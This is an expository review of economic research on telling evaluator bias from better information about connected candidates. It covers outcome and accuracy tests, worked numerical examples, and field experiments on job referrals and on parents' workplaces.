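# Whether evaluators favour people they know out of bias or because they know more about them

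## How to tell better information from a lower standard

People who hire, promote, elect or fund others often know some of the candidates already, and the candidates they know tend to do better. *Why the Referential Treatment?* (Pallais and Sands, 2016) cites a large body of labour-market research finding that firms are more likely to hire applicants whom their own employees recommend. Evaluators may go easier on people they know, or they may know more about them and so pick out the good ones with more confidence. Either would make known candidates win more often, so a gap in success rates alone can't distinguish between the two.

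Telling better information from a lower standard matters because the remedies conflict. *Discrimination in Hiring* (Benson, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2023) studies managers and workers of the same or different race. It points out that a hiring quota raises productivity if managers have been favouring their own group, but lowers it if they cannot judge applicants from the other group well. Tools that give managers more information about applicants help only if managers lacked that information. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013) similarly points out that an organisation that allows only impartial evaluators on its expert committees may lose the people who understand the work.

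A *connection*, or tie, is any relation between evaluator and candidate that predates the evaluation, such as kinship, friendship, or a shared hometown, workplace or research field. The *bar* is the lowest expected quality at which an evaluator accepts a candidate. *Bias* means setting a lower bar for connected candidates than for others. An *information advantage* means judging connected candidates' quality more precisely than others'. Part of that precision comes from *soft information*, which is knowledge about a candidate that is not in the file, such as their reliability or temperament. An evaluator can have both a bias and an information advantage, and this case is the hardest to detect.

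Researchers have tried to separate bias from information in company hiring, relations between managers and staff, elections to the Chinese academies, Spanish professorships, US grant review and government patronage. The same question now arises for language models that score answers, because they tend to rate their own answers higher than other models' answers.

### Where the two explanations come from

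The idea of a lower standard goes back to Gary Becker's 1957 work on discrimination. In Becker's model, as summarised in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2022), employers bear a private cost for each Black worker they hire, even though Black and white workers are equally productive. If employers instead get a private pleasure from hiring friends, they will accept friends of lower expected quality than strangers. The main objection, which Onuchic takes from Kenneth Arrow, is that acting on this preference costs money, so competitors without it should eventually take over the market. Later models answered Arrow by making job search slow and costly. The objection has little force for many evaluators anyway. *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2020) notes that public officials such as bail judges do not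 compete for cases, so market forces can do little to reduce their biases. Members of an academy or a grant panel are in much the same position.

Edmund Phelps proposed the rival account, unequal information, in 1972. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, restate it compactly. An employer wants to know a worker's true skill *q* but sees only a score *y* = *q* + *u*, where *u* is random error. The employer's best estimate is

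E(*q* | *y*) = (1 − γ)α + γ*y*, with γ = Var(*q*) / (Var(*q*) + Var(*u*)),

where α is the average skill of the worker's group. If the score is very noisy, γ is close to 0 and the employer falls back on the group average. If the score is reliable, γ is close to 1 and the employer takes it nearly at face value. So when two groups have the same average skill but one has more reliable scores, a high scorer from the reliable group looks better than an equally high scorer from the other group, and a low scorer looks worse.

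Aigner and Cain concluded that if the employer hires everybody and pays each worker's expected skill, the gains at the top cancel the losses at the bottom, and both groups earn the same on average. The result changes in their selection-truncation model, which they adapted from the psychologist R. L. Thorndike, because the employer hires only from the upper end. In their extreme version, scores are perfectly reliable for one group and worthless for the other, and the cut-off is average skill. Half of the first group clears it. Nobody from the second group is hired, because each of them looks average and hiring has costs. Aigner and Cain thought the model suited college admissions better than ordinary labour markets. A contest for a professorship or a grant is more like admissions.

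In these models, how precisely an employer can judge a candidate depends on the candidate's group. Cornell and Welch (1996), in *Culture, Information, and Screening Discrimination*, instead assumed that employers judge applicants of their own background more accurately. The applicant they rank highest is then likely to share their background, even when employers have no preference between groups and the groups do not differ in quality. Cornell and Welch expected this effect to be most common and longest-lasting in sectors where quality matters and is hard to observe.

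### A worked example

Suppose quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 among both acquaintances and strangers. The evaluator sees each candidate's quality plus some noise, calculates the candidate's expected quality from that, and accepts anyone whose expected quality is at least 0.5.

For strangers, the noise has variance 3, so γ is 1/4 and a stranger needs a signal of 2 to reach the bar. Expected quality among strangers has a standard deviation of 0.5, the square root of γ, so the bar is one standard deviation above the mean and 16% of strangers pass. For acquaintances, the noise has variance 1, so γ is 1/2 and a signal of 1 is enough. Their expected quality has a standard deviation of about 0.71, and 24% pass. Acquaintances are about 50% more likely to pass, even though the evaluator has no bias. The accepted acquaintances are also better, with an average quality of 0.92,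 compared with 0.76 for accepted strangers.

Bias can produce the same pass rate without any information advantage. If evaluators' assessments of acquaintances are as noisy as their assessments of strangers, but acquaintances face a lower bar of about 0.35, 24% of acquaintances again pass. Their average quality is now only 0.65.

Better information raises the average quality of accepted acquaintances and a lower bar reduces it, so the two effects can cancel out. If the evaluator has the better signal and also lowers the bar for acquaintances to about 0.29, about 34% of them pass, more than twice the rate for strangers, but the average quality of those accepted is 0.76 in both groups. Anyone comparing the quality of the two accepted groups would find no difference and might well conclude that the process was fair.

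| Candidates | Noise variance | Bar | Share accepted | Average quality of accepted | Variance of quality among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 3 | 0.50 | 16% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Acquaintances, better signal only | 1 | 0.50 | 24% | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Acquaintances, lower bar only | 3 | 0.35 | 24% | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Acquaintances, better signal and lower bar | 1 | 0.29 | 34% | 0.76 | 0.64 |

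Borjas and Goldberg (1978), in *Biased Screening and Discrimination in the Labor Market*, show the same opposing forces with four applicants from each of two groups, two of them qualified in each. In one case, a hiring test works perfectly for white applicants and is pure chance for Black applicants. Two from each group pass, but both white hires are qualified and only one Black hire is. In another case, the test is equally informative for both groups but passes three white applicants and one Black applicant. The Black hire is certain to be qualified, and one of the three white hires is unqualified. Their general case combines a stricter pass rate with a less reliable test, and the difference in quality between the two groups' hires can then go either way or vanish.

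The effect of better information also depends on how high the bar is. In the worked example, which has no bias, about 8% of acquaintances and 2% of strangers pass with a bar of 1, so a difference in information alone can produce a lopsided result in a very selective contest. With a bar at the average, 0, half of each group passes. With a bar of −0.5, better information *lowers* the acquaintances' chances: 76% pass, against 84% of strangers. When most candidates pass, the evaluator is mainly looking for reasons to reject, and finds more of them in people whose faults are visible. An evaluator can therefore know more about connected candidates without accepting them at a higher rate.

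### The outcome test and the marginal candidate

The comparison of averages is called the *outcome test*, and it too comes from Becker. As Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) explain in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Becker proposed looking at how accepted applicants turn out, because comparing acceptance rates doesn't work when applicants may differ in ways the researcher cannot see. If minority borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank has probably held them to a higher standard. By the same logic, if connected hires perform worse than other hires, the employer has probably held them to a lower one.

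To tell better information from a lower standard, we need to know the quality of *marginal candidates*, those who only just cleared or only just missed the bar. The data usually give only the average for everyone who cleared it. Simoiu and colleagues give a simple example from policing. Suppose each white driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, each Black driver has either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. Searches of white drivers then succeed 75% of the time and searches of Black drivers 50% of the time, even though officers apply the same threshold to everyone. The gap comes from drivers far above that threshold. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

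Their second example is more relevant to ties. They construct two imaginary cities with identical statistics: police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. In the first city, officers search red drivers at 30% suspicion and blue drivers at 35%, so they treat red drivers more harshly. In the second, the thresholds are 30% for red and 25% for blue, so they treat blue drivers more harshly. The statistics match because officers in the second city can tell guilty from innocent more easily among blue drivers. Unequal precision, which is what an information advantage means, was enough on its own to reverse the correct verdict.

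The outcome test is still useful in one direction. In the worked example, with a common bar, a better signal always raises the average quality of those accepted. So if accepted acquaintances turn out worse than accepted strangers, better information cannot be the reason, and a lower bar is the natural explanation. If they turn out equal or better, the evaluator may still be biased. This reasoning assumes that acquaintances and strangers have the same distribution of quality, which is often false. If acquaintances were better on average by 0.2 but were judged with the same noise and bar as strangers, 27% of them would pass, with an average quality of 0.81, without any bias or information advantage.

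Statisticians have tried several fixes. Simoiu and colleagues estimate the thresholds and the distributions of suspicion together, using 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) object that such estimates depend on the exact form of the model and that the data alone cannot determine them. They propose a simpler test, which infers discrimination against a group only if it has both a lower acceptance rate and better outcomes among those accepted. They prove that this inference is correct whenever the ratio of the two groups' distributions of expected quality only rises or only falls across the whole scale. They found that this condition roughly held between racial groups in lending, law school, bail and policing data.

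There is little reason to expect it to hold when evaluators have ties to some of the people they judge. Gaebler and Goel give an example of it failing, in which lenders apply the same 50% threshold to two groups but can judge applicants from one of them more easily. That group gets fewer loans (38% against 50%) and repays more of them (67% against 62%), so an analyst would wrongly infer discrimination against it. The same thing happens in the worked example when the bar is a generous −0.5. Fewer acquaintances than strangers pass, and those who do average 0.29, against 0.14 for strangers who pass. By the combined test, the evaluator seems unfair to acquaintances, even though everyone faced the same bar.

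Benson and colleagues learn more by looking at the spread of performance as well as its average. A lower standard widens the spread slightly because it lets in weaker people, while better information narrows it by preventing mistakes. In the table above, the spread reveals the bias in the case where the averages are equal. The variance is 0.64 among accepted acquaintances and 0.80 among accepted strangers, which means the evaluator had better information about the acquaintances. With information that good and an unbiased standard, the evaluator would have accepted acquaintances averaging 0.92. The method needs performance measured on a continuous scale, such as sales, and their version assumes normal distributions.

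Benson and colleagues also add up each racial group's average output under managers of the same race and compare the total with the one for mismatched pairs. If one group's workers are better, or one group's managers are stricter, the difference enters both totals and cancels out. However, the method can only detect relative bias, so it misses bias when every manager undervalues the same group.

A more direct approach is to find the marginal candidates, which is possible when cases are randomly assigned to evaluators who differ in strictness. Some defendants are released only because they drew a slightly more lenient bail judge, and their later conduct shows roughly what standard the judges apply. The method would work perfectly in the worked example, where the marginal stranger has an expected quality of 0.5 and the marginal acquaintance 0.29, whatever the averages are.

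Canay and colleagues show that even this test can find bias where there is none, or miss it where it exists, unless the evaluator cares only about the outcome that the researcher measures. Suppose, in the same example, that half the candidates in each group are good teachers, and that the evaluator counts good teaching as worth 0.4 of quality. Good teachers then get in at an expected quality of 0.1 and the rest at 0.5, whether or not they know the evaluator. The marginal candidates include both kinds, but the mixture differs between groups because the signals differ in precision. Marginal strangers average about 0.25 in measured quality and marginal acquaintances about 0.28. This small gap arises without any bias, even though good teaching is equally common in both groups. Canay and colleagues conclude that a researcher needs detailed knowledge of the institution to justify the test. The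 abstract of *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* describes a more modest use for it, as evidence that a decision-maker is not ranking people by an accurate prediction of the outcome that the job requires. The cause could still be affection, some other aim or error.

Caution is another possible cause. Aigner and Cain consider an employer who dislikes risk and marks each worker down in proportion to the uncertainty that remains after the test. In the worked example, that uncertainty is a variance of 0.75 for strangers and 0.5 for acquaintances. If the evaluator subtracts 0.4 times the variance, strangers lose 0.30 and acquaintances 0.20, so an acquaintance can get in with an expected quality 0.1 lower than a stranger's. This is bias by the definition above, even though it doesn't come from fondness for friends. Aigner and Cain doubted that caution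 could explain large pay gaps, partly because big firms can spread the risk over many hires, which a committee filling a single post cannot do.

### The accuracy test

The *accuracy test* examines how closely verdicts follow the quality of candidates, rather than how accepted candidates turn out. It requires some measure of quality for rejected candidates as well as accepted ones. Li's version, designed for grant review, is the clearest.

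In the worked example, a strong candidate has a true quality of 2 and a weak one has a quality of −1. As strangers, they have a 50% and a 4% chance of acceptance. If the evaluator has better information about them, the strong candidate's chance rises to 84% and the weak one's falls to 2%. If the evaluator is biased and applies a lower standard with the same information as for strangers, both chances rise, to 63% and 8%.

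Li turns this into a regression. Let *D* be the decision, *Q* the quality of the application, *R* equal to 1 if the applicant has a tie to the reviewer and 0 otherwise, and *U* the value of the committee's alternative use of the money, which sets the bar:

*D* = *a*₀ + *a*₁*Q* + *a*₂*R* + *a*₃*RQ* + *a*₄*U* + *a*₅*RU* + error.

The coefficient *a*₂ measures bias, the advantage connected applicants get regardless of quality. *a*₃ measures the information advantage, how much more decisions respond to quality when the applicant is connected. Li derives these interpretations from a model in which the reviewer gets a private benefit *B* from funding a connected applicant and observes quality with an error spread evenly over a fixed range. In this model, *a*₂ is proportional to *B*, and *a*₃ is positive exactly when the range of error is narrower for connected applicants. The terms in *U* account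 for the effect of selectivity itself on how well decisions track quality. Without them, a connection that only lowered the standard could look like one that improved judgement.

In the model, the committee knows that the reviewer is partial but follows the advice as long as *B* is small enough for the expertise to be worth having. If *B* is too large, the committee ignores the advice and connected applicants get nothing. Bias therefore survives in such a committee only because the other members tolerate it for the sake of the information.

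Li also shows that two applicants of equal quality can have different chances without any bias, though critics of grant review often assume that such a difference must be bias. In the worked example, an exactly average candidate, with a quality of 0, has a 12% chance as a stranger and a 16% chance as an acquaintance with no bias at all, because evaluators can trust a good signal more when it is clearer. Telling bias from better information therefore requires looking at the whole pattern across weak and strong candidates. That pattern separates neatly into a level and a slope only under Li's assumption about errors. With normally distributed noise the two partly mix, so Li checks that the results hold when the effects need not be straight lines.

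An evaluator who reads strangers' files carelessly will also be more accurate about friends, and so will pass the accuracy test. Onuchic reviews models in which employers choose how much attention to give each applicant, and others in which they never learn much about workers from a disfavoured group. In such cases, the gap in accuracy and the benefit of having a friend on the panel are both real, but reading the other files more carefully might have closed the gap.

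### Chance ties and accepting everyone

If researchers could observe true quality, they would need nothing else for the accuracy test. In practice, they have only imperfect measures such as citations, sales or ratings. Evaluators' friends may be better than strangers in ways these measures miss, and researchers running the regression would then mistake the difference for bias. Li addresses this by looking for variation in evaluators' ties that is unrelated to quality.

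A lottery is the cleanest source of such variation. When chance decides who sits on a committee, equally good candidates differ only in whether somebody they know was drawn, so any gap in their success must be caused by the tie. The lottery doesn't show whether evaluators had a better signal or set a lower bar, because in the worked example both would produce 24% against 16%. Researchers who have random ties therefore still need an outcome test or an accuracy test, but they can run either on groups of candidates that are alike.

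Another approach is to remove the bar. Pallais and Sands, working in an online labour market, invited both workers whom earlier hires had recommended and workers nobody had recommended, and hired everyone who applied at a low enough wage. They argue that among workers an employer chose, the recommended ones could perform better, worse or the same, even if the recommendations contained good news about them, because the employer had already used that news in choosing. Hiring everyone who applies makes the difference between the groups visible. An evaluator can learn from a connection that connected applicants are better on average, or can use it to rank them more finely, but a comparison of group averages detects only the first kind of information. And since nobody is choosing, the design cannot show whether ordinary employers set a lower bar for people they know.

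### When the tie changes the outcome

All of this assumes that quality is fixed at the moment of choice, but a tie can also affect performance after the job begins. A worker may try harder so as not to embarrass the friend who recommended them, or may coast because the friend will cover for them. A manager may give an acquaintance more help. Benson and colleagues consider a third explanation alongside taste and screening, which is that people of the same group work better together. This raises hiring, average output and the spread of output among matched pairs. It can also conceal bias. In the worked example, connected hires who faced a lower bar average 0.65 against 0.76 for strangers, so help worth about 0.11 after the hire would close the gap and hide the lower bar. Coasting would reduce connected hires' output and could make an honest evaluator look biased. To get round this problem,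 Pallais and Sands offered the same workers jobs at a new firm where the people who had recommended them did not work.

Favouritism can also distort the measure of success. If the friend who hired a worker also writes the performance review, a good review is weak evidence that the worker was a good choice. Measures that look objective have the same problem to a lesser degree. Li describes two scientists with equally good proposals, one of whom wins a grant through bias. The winner can then do more research and publish more papers, which makes the biased decision look like a good one. Established scientists may also be cited more because they are established, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. If well-connected applicants are also well known, their citation counts reflect the whole field's favouritism, which hides the committee's bias. Both effects make bias look smaller than it is,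 so a study that relies on citations and still finds bias has, if anything, understated it.

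## Referred workers in company records and hiring experiments

Many firms encourage their staff to refer people they know for open jobs. *The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals* (Burks, Cowgill and colleagues, 2015) compares referred applicants with other applicants, using the personnel records of seven call-centre firms, a trucking firm and a high-tech firm. The call centres were 6.3 percentage points more likely to hire a referred applicant, on a base rate of 19%, and the trucking firm was 10 points more likely, on a base rate of 17%. Referred applicants had almost the same test scores as the rest, so the firms were not just picking people who tested better.

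Once hired, referred workers were about as productive as other workers on most measures. Where the two groups differed, referred workers did better. Referred truckers had fewer accidents, referred employees at the high-tech firm produced more patents, and referred workers quit less often. In call centres and trucking, they also brought in more profit per worker, mainly because they stayed longer and cost less to recruit.

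An outcome test on these figures gives different results for output and profit. The firms seem to have held everyone to the same standard if judged by output, but by profit they seem to have been too hard on referred applicants and should have hired more of them. Neither conclusion is safe, because a lower bar for referred applicants, combined with better information about them, can produce the same figures. The accident rates suggest that firms may have had better information, since a friend is likely to know whether someone drives carelessly and a test may not show it. But people may also drive more carefully when a friend's reputation is at stake.

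At the high-tech firm, referred employees got better subjective reviews, but apart from patents they did no better on objective measures of their work. Reviewers may have been kinder to people who had friends in the firm. Or the reviews may have captured qualities that the objective measures left out, such as helpfulness to colleagues, which are the kind a referrer would know about. To find out, a firm would need reviewers who did not know which employees had been referred.

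Referral hiring also involves two judgements, often by different people. An employee decides which of the people they know to recommend, and a manager who may never have met the applicant decides whom to hire. Even if the manager is impartial, the employee can show favouritism by recommending the friend who needs a job instead of the friend who would do it best.

### Why firms use referrals

Economists have proposed several reasons for firms to prefer referred applicants, and only some involve knowing more about the applicant. In James Montgomery's 1991 model, able workers tend to know other able workers, so an employer who is pleased with an employee has a reason to hire that employee's friends, even if the employee has no particular insight into them.

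In other models, such as Curtis Simon and John Warner's from 1992, a referral makes the employer less uncertain about how well a worker will suit the job. Referred workers should then start on higher pay and leave less often, and their pay advantage should shrink as the employer gets to know its other workers. Pallais and Sands cite Brown, Setren and Topa's study of a single firm, which found this pattern. They also cite studies by Pistaferri and by Bentolila, Michelacci and Suarez in which people who found work through informal contacts earned less than others, a result that fits these models badly.

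In a second group of theories, referrals affect how workers behave after they are hired. In Adriana Kugler's model, referred workers feel bad about working less hard than the friend who recommended them. In Rachel Heath's, the firm can punish the referrer if the new worker does badly, so the referrer has a reason to press the new worker to do well. Heath found that the wages of referrers and the people they had referred tend to move together, as her model predicts. A firm might value referrals because they make workers try harder, even if it learns nothing from them about who is good.

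Other explanations involve neither information nor discipline. Referrals may be a cheap way to find applicants. Firms may hire friends and relatives of their staff as a favour. People with jobs may tell those closest to them about a vacancy first, as Scott Boorman assumed in 1975, so that strangers never get to apply.

### Why records of hires mislead

Studies of company records disagree on whether referred workers perform better than others. Pallais and Sands cite Castilla, who found that referred workers at a call centre performed better, and Blau, who found that referred bank tellers performed worse. Burks and colleagues found little difference. All three results could come from employers who learn something useful from referrals and act on it.

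Informative referrals could lead to better hires but also, less obviously, to equal or worse ones. An employer who counts a referral in an applicant's favour will hire referred people with fairly weak files, while strangers need outstanding files to be hired. Some of the strangers hired will be well above the bar, and they may outperform referred colleagues who only just cleared it.

Pallais and Sands used their own data to demonstrate the problem. They had hired 435 people for an online job, 255 of them referred, and knew how often each one had submitted the day's work. They imagined an employer who could hire only half of these people and chose those with the highest predicted submission rates. They ran the exercise three times, varying what the employer could see.

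| What the employer sees | Referred applicants hired | Other applicants hired | Work submitted by referred hires | Work submitted by other hires | Work submitted by all hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all applicants) | – | – | 77% | 63% | 71% |
| Résumés only | 58% | 39% | 83% | 70% | 78.5% |
| Referrals only | 85% | 0% | 77% | – | 77.5% |
| Résumés and referrals | 79% | 9% | 79% | 76% | 79.1% |

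Referred hires are much better than the others when the employer ignores referrals, but the gap falls to 3 points when the employer uses them, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a group of this size. Someone who saw only the records of the employer who used referrals would probably conclude that referrals contain little information. They might also suspect favouritism, because the referred hires had weaker résumés, even though the employer was trying only to get the work done.

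In the last column, an employer who already has the résumés gains only 0.6 points in submitted work by also learning who was referred, while the share of non-referred applicants who get a job falls from 39% to 9%. An unbiased employer could therefore reject nearly all non-referred applicants for a very small benefit. The exact figures depend on this applicant pool, where most workers were referred, and on the assumption that the employer hires half of the pool.

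### Hiring every applicant

Pallais and Sands did the hiring themselves, on the online freelance marketplace oDesk in the first half of 2013, so that an employer's screening would not affect the results. They hired experienced workers in the Philippines, gave them a short task, and asked each to name up to three others who would do a good job. They then invited the people named, along with a random sample of Filipino workers whom nobody had recommended, and hired everyone who applied at $3 an hour or less. Referrals were already useful at this stage, because 68% of the referred workers applied, compared with 6% of the others. The referred workers also had more experience and better ratings from past employers, and they asked for lower wages.

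Pallais and Sands ran the selection experiment, which deals most directly with information, four months after this first job. They invented a firm with a different name, location and writing style, and used it to offer work to all 435 people. None of the referrers worked there. Of the referred workers, 68% accepted, compared with 51% of the others. The job was to visit three musicians' Twitter pages every day for five days and answer ten questions about them. Referred workers submitted answers on 76% of the days, compared with about 66% for the others. When the firm offered more of the same work, 82% of the referred workers applied, compared with about 62% of the others. Referred workers were not noticeably more accurate: they answered 36% of questions correctly, compared with about 33% for the others.

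Some of this information was on the workers' résumés. When Pallais and Sands controlled for characteristics such as experience, past earnings, ratings, test results and education, the gap in acceptances fell from 17 points to less than 5 and was no longer statistically significant. The gap in submitted work stayed at about 11 points. An employer could thus have used the résumés to predict who would accept the job, but not to predict referred workers' greater reliability in submitting work, which is a typical piece of soft information.

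A trial period would not have fully replaced the referral either. Pallais and Sands compared workers on the last day of the original six-day job, controlling for their résumés and their performance on the first five days. Non-referred workers were still 17 percentage points less likely to submit anything than referred workers whose referrers could not see their results.

One weakness of the samples is that people chose whether to take part. The non-referred workers were the few who had answered an invitation from an unknown firm, and about half of them then turned down the second offer. If those who said yes both times were unusually keen, the experiment understates how much better referred workers were than typical strangers.

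Some referrals were more informative than others. Workers who did their own job reliably tended to recommend reliable people, and this still held four months later at the new firm. People recommended by the worst-performing fifth of referrers did worse than people without a referral. A firm that gives every referral the same weight will therefore make some poor hires, even if referrals are informative on average.

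The closeness of the tie mattered too, though the evidence is weaker. Referrers reported how well they knew the person, how often they interacted and how many acquaintances they shared. Close friends had weaker résumés than more distant acquaintances, with lower earnings, less time on oDesk and fewer degrees. But among people with similar résumés, those with ties one standard deviation stronger were about 4 percentage points more likely to submit their work in the original job. In the second job the difference was about 3 percentage points and not statistically significant. Comparing résumés may therefore make employees who recommend close friends seem to be favouring them, when in fact the employees know something that the résumés leave out.

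### Pressure and teamwork

Referred workers might also perform well because they don't want to let their friends down. Pallais and Sands tested this during the original job, in their peer influence experiment. The workers answered questions about a table of flights every other day for 12 days. For a random half of the referrers, the researchers sent out reports after each working day on how the referred worker was doing, and implied that the referrer's promotion depended on it. They told the other referrers that only their own work would count towards promotion, and told the workers they had referred that their friends would never see their results.

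The pressure seems to have been real, since many referrers wrote back to apologise when their friend had missed a day. But it had little measurable effect on the friends. Referred workers whose friends were not watching submitted work on 76% of days, compared with about 63% for non-referred workers. Monitoring raised the referred workers' figure by another 4 points, which could easily be chance. The estimate is imprecise, though, and the data are also consistent with an effect of up to about 12 points, almost as large as the gap between unwatched referred workers and non-referred ones. Referred workers also did well at the invented firm, where their friends had nothing at stake, which is better evidence against pressure as the main explanation.

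Working alongside the referrer made much more difference. In the team experiment, pairs of workers wrote slogans for public service announcements, such as ones encouraging drivers to wear seat belts. Each partner received a different instruction, such as to make the slogan three words long or to write it in capital letters, and both had to submit the same slogan. Referred workers did this task once with their own referrer and once with someone else's. They agreed on a slogan about 71% of the time with their own referrer and 34% of the time with the other one. The slogan met both instructions about 25% of the time with their own referrer and 14% with the other.

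When the partners did not know each other, referred workers were no better than non-referred workers at agreeing on a slogan, although they were more likely to submit one. Their advantage in teamwork therefore came from knowing their partners, not from a general talent for cooperation. If a company places new hires next to the friends who recommended them, its records will not separate this benefit from the quality of the people hired.

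How far these results apply to ordinary jobs is uncertain. The referrers' previous jobs on oDesk had paid $237 on average and lasted 81 working hours. Pallais and Sands paid nothing for a referral, and referrers did not know what the task would be, so they could not choose people particularly suited to it. Pallais and Sands argue that referrals are probably at least as informative elsewhere, because most employees care more about their standing with their employer and will choose more carefully. But people also have a stronger reason to overlook the faults of a friend or brother when they can offer him a permanent job than when they can offer only a few days' work at $3 an hour.

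### Whom people recommend

*Who Gets the Job Referral?* (Beaman and Magruder, 2012) describes an experiment in Kolkata on the temptation to help a friend or relative. The researchers recruited men door to door for a temporary laboratory, where 561 of them solved puzzles by arranging coloured squares according to logical rules. Each man got 135 rupees, more than a typical day's income in the area. As he left, the researchers offered him a further payment to come back with a male friend or relative who would be good at the task.

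The researchers varied this payment at random. Some men were offered a flat fee of 60, 80 or 110 rupees for bringing anyone. Others were offered 60 rupees plus a bonus of up to 20 or up to 50 rupees that depended on how well their friend did. When the men came back, the researchers announced that everyone on a bonus contract would get the full bonus regardless of their friend's performance. These men had therefore chosen their friends with the bonus in mind, but no longer had a reason to promise them a share of it for working harder. Differences in the friends' scores should then reflect who they were, not how hard they tried.

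A simple model explains the design. Suppose a man is choosing between a friend who seems able and a friend who seems less able but whom he would rather help. Let σ₁ be what he gains personally from bringing the able friend and σ₂ what he gains from bringing the other one, whether in gratitude, future favours or the pleasure of helping. Let β be the probability that his impression of a friend's ability is correct, from 0.5 (pure guesswork) to 1, and let *P* be the bonus for bringing someone able. His expected bonus is β*P* with the friend who seems able and (1 − β)*P* with the other, so he brings the one who seems able if

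(2β − 1)*P* > σ₂ − σ₁.

The right-hand side is his bias, and β is the quality of his information. With a bonus of 50 rupees and a β of 0.9, he will choose on ability if he loses less than 40 rupees' worth of goodwill by doing so. With a β of 0.6 the limit is 10 rupees' worth, and with a β of 0.5 no bonus will make him choose on ability. A flat fee does not appear in the formula because he gets it whomever he brings, so it can affect whether he brings anyone but not whom he picks.

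This makes the experiment unusually informative about both information and bias. If a bonus leads people to bring more able friends, they must have both, because they can tell who is able but had some reason to bring someone else when there was no bonus. If a bonus makes no difference, the result is harder to interpret, because people may lack information, know nobody more able, have been choosing on ability all along, or care about their relatives too much for 50 rupees to matter.

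The larger bonus did change whom people brought. Among men on flat fees, about 15% brought a relative and about 13% brought a co-worker. Men who could earn the larger bonus were about 7 percentage points less likely to bring a relative and about 8 points more likely to bring a co-worker. Relatives have more to offer in return for a favour. In Beaman and Magruder's survey, more than 35% of gifts were between relatives and only 2% were between co-workers. The size of the flat fee had no detectable effect on whom people brought.

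On average, however, the bonus did not produce better scores. Only the men who had done well on the puzzles themselves responded by bringing people who also did well. Under the larger bonus, a man who scored one standard deviation higher brought a friend who scored, on average, 0.37 standard deviations higher. Under flat fees, there was almost no relationship between the two scores. The able men evidently knew people who were good at puzzles and could recognise them, but did not bring them unless their own pay depended on the friend's score. This result is hard to explain without both bias and an information advantage.

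The less able men changed their behaviour too, bringing fewer relatives and more co-workers, but this didn't improve their choices. Beaman and Magruder had asked everyone how many of the four puzzles their friend would solve. Among the able men, friends they expected to solve all four scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher than friends they expected to solve none. Among the less able men, these predictions were almost useless. Bad judgement therefore at least partly explains their poor choices, although Beaman and Magruder can't rule out that these men also knew fewer people who were good at puzzles.

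About 28% of the men did not return with a friend. This could distort the comparisons, because able men were more likely to return if they stood to gain the larger bonus. Beaman and Magruder corrected for this using rainfall. Rain during a man's three-day window for returning made him much less likely to come back, but should not have affected anyone's performance on indoor puzzles. A simpler method, counting every missing friend as having solved no puzzles, gave similar results.

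The able men's referrals, like those on oDesk, contained information that an employer could not easily have got elsewhere. Young and well-educated friends did better at the puzzles, as did those with high scores on standard tests of reasoning and memory. But controlling for all of these characteristics, and for occupation and income, only changed the figure from 0.37 to 0.38.

In *Job Referrals and Strategic Network Formation*, Witte (2018) found a similar conflict between ability and loyalty in Addis Ababa. He mapped the social ties among 739 people in 16 neighbourhoods, set up a small data-entry firm there, and let its workers invite others for later days of work. When workers had no financial incentive, the people they invited were no more productive than people the firm invited at random. When workers' pay depended on their invitee's output, invitees produced about 18% more than those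 invited without an incentive. Much of the difference came from workers returning favours. Someone who had invited a neighbour was almost 30 percentage points more likely to be invited back by that neighbour than by a random worker, and people invited in return produced 5–10% less than others, although everyone earned the same piece rate.

Referrals that cost the employer nothing therefore contained useful information on oDesk but none in Addis Ababa. One possible reason is that Pallais and Sands had told their referrers about a chance of promotion and a lasting relationship with the firm, which gave them some reason to choose well. Another is that Witte's random workers came from the same neighbourhoods as the referred ones, while the strangers on oDesk came from a national pool, and simply knowing a good worker may distinguish a person from others in that pool. The workers in Addis Ababa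 also had more opportunity to trade favours because they had several rounds.

### Parents and children

Parents are especially likely to favour their children as job candidates, and they also know them especially well. Kramarz and Skans (2014), in *When Strong Ties are Strong*, used records covering the whole Swedish population to follow nearly 600,000 young people who finished school or university between 1988 and 1995. About 10% found their first stable job at a workplace where a parent worked. The figure was 14% for those who left after compulsory school and 3% for university graduates.

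Children might have ended up at these workplaces anyway, because they live nearby and have often trained for similar work. Kramarz and Skans therefore compared classmates, meaning people who graduated in the same year, from the same school, in the same field. For each workplace, they took the classmates who had a parent there and calculated the share who got a job there, then subtracted the same share for classmates without a parent there. A parent's presence had a large effect. There was no such effect if the parent worked at a different site of the same firm or had recently left. Inherited skills can't explain this difference, because children keep those skills when a parent changes jobs.

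The parent must have been doing something to help, but it is harder to say whether they vouched for the child or used their influence to get the child hired. The effect was larger for young people with poor grades and little education, and for those whose training did not prepare them for a specific occupation. A stranger can tell least about these young people from a certificate, and they are the ones who most need a favour. The effect was also larger when the parent had high pay and long service, perhaps because the employer trusted the parent's word or because the parent had more influence.

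Pay provides better evidence. The parent's wage growth dropped sharply in the year the child joined, even though the firm's profits tended to be rising then. If the parent had simply given the employer valuable information, we would expect a reward rather than a smaller raise. Pallais and Sands take the drop as a sign that firms hire employees' children as a favour to the parents. The children also started on lower pay than comparable recruits at the same workplace, whereas the theory that referrals reduce uncertainty predicts higher starting pay. However, they caught up within about three years and stayed longer than the others, so they can't have been very poor hires.

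If families pay for these jobs through lower wages, a firm could hire a weaker candidate without losing money, so the arrangement may survive the competition that Arrow expected to drive out biased employers. But parents might instead accept a smaller raise as a kind of guarantee, which the firm keeps in case the child performs badly. That would be closer to Heath's theory of discipline than to nepotism.

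Records of firms' performance don't settle the question either. Kramarz and Skans found that more productive workplaces were more likely to hire the children of their staff, as Montgomery's theory predicts, since good workers should have good contacts. But they acknowledge that successful firms may instead hire relatives because they can afford the inefficiency, and that they cannot separate the two explanations.

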